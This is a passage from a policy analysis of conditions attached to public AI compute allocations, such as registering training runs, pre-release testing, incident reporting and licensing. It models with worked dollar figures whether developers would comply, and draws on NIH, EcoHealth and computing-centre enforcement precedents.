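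As with data downloaded from NIH, stopping access doesn't recover a model that the developer has already copied.

Large developers can buy compute elsewhere, and some of them supply it to the government. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that 11 companies committed AI tools and compute credits to the programme's consortium, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI. Losing a public allocation would hurt companies like these much less than a university laboratory or a start-up that can't afford its own chips.

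### A $20 million allocation

Suppose the government gives a start-up $20 million of compute to use over twelve months. That would be a very large public award, since NSF lists Microsoft's contribution of cloud credits to the entire NAIRR pilot as $20 million. It would be modest by industry standards. In 2022 Heim and Anderljung cited an estimate of $9 million to $23 million for training PaLM, then a leading Google language model, and the largest training runs now cost far more.

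In return, the developer accepts four duties. The table matches each one to its closest case and predicts what would happen.

| Duty | Closest case | What the developer could lose when the duty comes due | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register each training run | Depositing papers | Much of the allocation | Almost all runs registered, some with poor descriptions |
| Pass a government test before release | The growth limit in EcoHealth's grant | $5 million if it releases in month nine | Likely compliance early in the year, doubtful later |
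| Report incidents for two years | Posting trial results | Future awards only | Many reports late or missing |
| License the model if an agency demands it | March-in rights | Its exclusive control of the model | The agency never demands a licence, though the threat might win a concession |

Registration should work because it is cheap and software can check it. Blocking a project's jobs for a month would cost the developer about $1.7 million, if it uses compute evenly and the provider doesn't extend the allocation. If failing to register a run led to that block, even a 1 percent chance of it would be an expected loss of about $17,000, compared with an assumed $1,000 of staff time to register. Compliance would probably be higher than the closest measured rate, 82 percent for papers after NIH introduced its hold, because NIH checked papers once a year, while a computing centre could refuse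 to start an unregistered run.

Developers are much less likely to comply with incident reporting, because the allocation would have run out before most reports came due. The share of missing reports could be higher than the roughly 30 percent the FDA found for trial results. Nobody could measure it, because the government has no list of the incidents a developer has kept to itself, whereas the FDA knows which trials have finished.

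The provider could make it riskier to stay silent by requiring a signed statement every quarter, even when there is nothing to report. A false statement would be easier to punish than a missing report. But it might not support a case under the False Claims Act, because that law covers requests for money or property, and a court might have to decide whether computer time counts as either.

The licensing duty would probably end up like march-in rights, with an agency reluctant to use an untested power against a company it wants to work with. Unlike march-in rights, it would also have to require the developer to deposit a copy of the model with the agency in advance. A patent is public, so a licensee can read how the invention works, but permission to use a model is useless without the file. With the file, a licensee could start using the model within days, without the factory or FDA approval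 that a generic drug company needs. But if the agency first spent seven months on a march-in proceeding, a better model would probably be available by the time it finished.

### The test before release

The test matters most for safety, and its timing makes it hard to enforce. Suppose waiting for the test would cost the developer $8 million in lost sales, and the only penalty for skipping it is losing the rest of the allocation. Under the p × L > C rule, the developer has a financial reason to wait only if the chance of being cut off is greater than $8 million divided by the value of the remaining compute.

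| Time of release | Compute remaining | Chance of a cut-off needed to make waiting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the award | $20 million | Over 40% |
| End of month 3 | $15 million | Over 53% |
| End of month 6 | $10 million | Over 80% |
| End of month 9 | $5 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| End of month 12 | Nothing | Even certainty is not enough |

After a little more than seven months, even if the developer is certain to be cut off, the penalty is too small to deter it from skipping the test. By month nine, the developer loses $5 million of compute by skipping the test but saves $8 million, so it comes out $3 million ahead. The remaining compute might be worth less than $5 million to a developer that has finished training, and more to one that can't find chips elsewhere.

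Paying the $20 million in quarterly instalments would make it easier to stop the compute, but it would not increase the amount left to withhold, which would still be $5 million at month nine. The provider has several other options.

If officials tested a nearly finished version while training continued, the final check might take days, and the delay might cost the developer $2 million instead of $8 million. A 40 percent chance of losing the last $5 million would then be roughly enough to offset that cost.

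It could also make the next award depend on the test. INCITE has historically accepted a quarter to a third of new proposals. If the developer has a 30 percent chance of winning another $20 million, that chance is worth $6 million. Together with the remaining $5 million, the developer could lose $11 million, so a 73 percent chance of losing both would be enough. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility already applies a similar rule to paperwork. It blocks a new ALCC project if one of the project's leaders is more than 15 days late with the final report on an earlier one.

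A repayment clause would be stronger in principle. If the developer also had to repay the $15 million of compute it had used, its possible loss would return to $20 million, and a 40 percent chance of enforcement would be roughly enough. But an official would have to pursue the claim, and a start-up might not have $15 million.

The most direct solution is to keep the model on the provider's machines until it passes the required test. Heim and Anderljung proposed a similar arrangement for other reasons. They wanted NAIRR to host models and let researchers use them through an API, which lets people send requests to a model without getting a copy of it. If the provider also controlled the copies saved during training, a developer that skipped the test would have to give up the model. Many companies would refuse those terms, and the provider would need security good enough to protect a valuable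 model from theft.

All these calculations assume that the developer and the provider agree on whether the model passed. To avoid a dispute like the one over EcoHealth's growth limit, a compute agreement would need to name the test, the version of the model and the passing score. It would also need to set a deadline for the government, since a developer shouldn't lose months of sales because officials have a backlog.

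### How far to trust the precedent

Heim and Anderljung already rely partly on precedent, since they modelled their tiers of compute on proposed rules for access to sensitive data. The case for relying on it further is that a compute provider could enforce conditions better than NIH, because it can check a duty before each job starts and doesn't have to recover money that a recipient has already spent. Computing centres have also used this kind of penalty before. By 2013, the *Project Reporting Policy* of the OLCF at Oak Ridge penalised late reports much as Argonne did. If a modest hold helped NIH raise compliance among busy scientists, a faster and more certain one should work at least as well for similarly burdensome duties.

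The best argument against relying on an automatic hold is that publicly provided compute may go to a different kind of recipient. The highest compliance rates in the record come from academic scientists, who earned little by withholding a paper and often needed another grant. An AI developer with a product to sell is more like a drug company, and the record contains no evidence that an automatic hold would make a company delay a profitable release.

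Both arguments can be right, because they mostly concern different duties. The record is a reasonable guide to compliance with easy duties such as registration and progress reports, especially when the user is a university. It is much weaker evidence about testing by a commercial developer, where its most useful lesson is that a severe penalty is unlikely to work if it comes after the recipient has taken the benefit.

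### Objections to conditions

Conditions might drive developers away. Joseph Allen predicted that NIH's access plans would do this to drug companies, and Davies and Vipra, who favour exploring conditions, share some of this concern. Evidence suggests that the 1989 pricing clause had at most a small effect on participation. INCITE also turns away most new proposals, so it could lose many applicants and still fill its machines.

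However, which applicants leave matters more than how many apply. The developers with the most money for chips can most easily refuse the conditions, and they are also the most likely to build highly capable models. A programme could keep its machines fully used while losing the users whose safety practices mattered most. Scaling the duties to the amount of compute, as Heim and Anderljung suggest, spares small users unnecessary work but does nothing to keep the large ones.

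Conditions on public compute would also not cover privately funded training. The government could reduce this gap by attaching the duty to the developer instead of the allocation, much as the July 2026 policy on pathogen research does with institutions. A developer that accepted public compute might then have to register large training runs on its own chips. That would make the offer less attractive, and $20 million wouldn't buy much influence over a company that had just committed $200 million to a government programme. The government would need a law to cover companies that take no public compute.

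Officials could also use the conditions as political leverage, as the Harvard dispute suggests. The danger is greater with compute because a provider can stop access without a hearing. Argonne lets users appeal a suspension, but the appeal goes to the facility's own director.

Arbitrary cut-offs would also weaken the safety conditions. Suppose a developer that skips the test at month six faces a 90 percent chance of losing its remaining $10 million of compute. Its expected loss is $9 million, so it does better to take the test even if the delay costs $8 million. If a developer that takes the test still has a 20 percent chance of losing its compute for political reasons, taking the test lowers the risk by only 70 percentage points. That reduction is worth $7 million, which is less than the delay costs, so the developer does better to skip the test.

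Written grounds and an outside appeal would reduce the danger but not remove it. Providers could also separate an emergency pause from punishment by limiting it to a few days and giving back the lost computing time if they find nothing wrong.

### Choices for a compute programme

The evidence for the choices below comes from research funding, so applying them to compute relies partly on analogy. The last column shows which choices measured results support and which rest mainly on a few cases or on reasoning.

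| Choice | Use in the $20 million example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Instalments | Release compute each quarter after the developer completes the duties then due | Evidence for cheap duties: compliance rose at NIH and Wellcome after they began withholding money |
| Automatic checks | Refuse to start a training run that has no registration | Some evidence: NIH's check on papers was partly automatic, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the hold |
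| Graduated sanctions | Block new jobs, then accounts, then future allocations | Mixed: NIH did suspend data users for short periods, but nobody measured whether this deterred others |
| A named enforcer | Give one office the duty to act by a fixed date | Analogy, mainly from the overdue EcoHealth report |
| Protected reporting | Reduce penalties for developers that report themselves, and protect staff who report a breach | Analogy, from export settlements and two university cybersecurity cases |

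The provider should time instalments to the duties as well as the calendar. If the test is due in month nine, the provider could reserve more than a quarter of the compute for the final months and exempt that reserve from any rule that takes back unused time. Even if a developer that missed the test were certain to be cut off, the reserve would have to be worth more than $8 million, or 40 percent of the award, to outweigh the $8 million delay. Holding back that much would slow a developer that needs most of its compute early, so testing an unfinished version is probably better for large training runs.

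The sanctions also need to allow for mistakes. A developer that forgets to register a run should regain access once it files the form, as Argonne Leadership Computing Facility users do when they submit a late report. Releasing a model that has failed its test is much more serious, so the provider should be able to go straight to the heaviest penalty.

NAIRR shows why a programme needs to name an enforcer. In a 2023 plan published by NSF, a federal task force proposed that a steering committee of agencies set the strategy and a government office oversee how users receive and use the resources. A separate operator would write the policies, while universities, companies and other providers would run the machines. ACCESS likewise lets the organisation that grants access, the project's leader and the computing centre each suspend a user. If several bodies can act, each may wait for another to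 do so. With cloud credits, the company that owns the machines may be the only one able to stop a job, and it may compete with the developer running it.

The enforcer should also be separate from the office that chooses projects. That office wants its projects to succeed, much as NIAID wanted to fund the research whose risks it was reviewing. An operations centre set up to support researchers would have a similar conflict of interest. A separate office could publish the number of duties that fell due, breaches found and sanctions imposed each year, so that outsiders could judge whether the conditions worked.

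The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *IT Access Agreement for ALCF Addendum* (2026) already requires users to report suspicious activity and security breaches, including on their own systems. Under the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's 2020 rules, users could lose their accounts and allocations for misuse. A user who has made a mistake may reasonably fear that reporting it will lead to such a penalty. NIH created this problem when it suspended data users who had reported themselves. A compute programme could promise a lighter penalty to developers that report within a few days, and let their employees go directly to the enforcer if managers won't report.

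A compute programme could test some of these choices instead of relying on analogy with research funding. For example, NAIRR could randomly assign half of its next 800 projects to an automatic block for late reports and send the rest only reminders. With 400 projects in each group, a rise in compliance from 75 to 82 percent, like the one at NIH, would more likely than not be distinguishable from chance. The results would provide evidence on lighter duties such as reporting, but little on whether companies would submit to a burdensome safety test.
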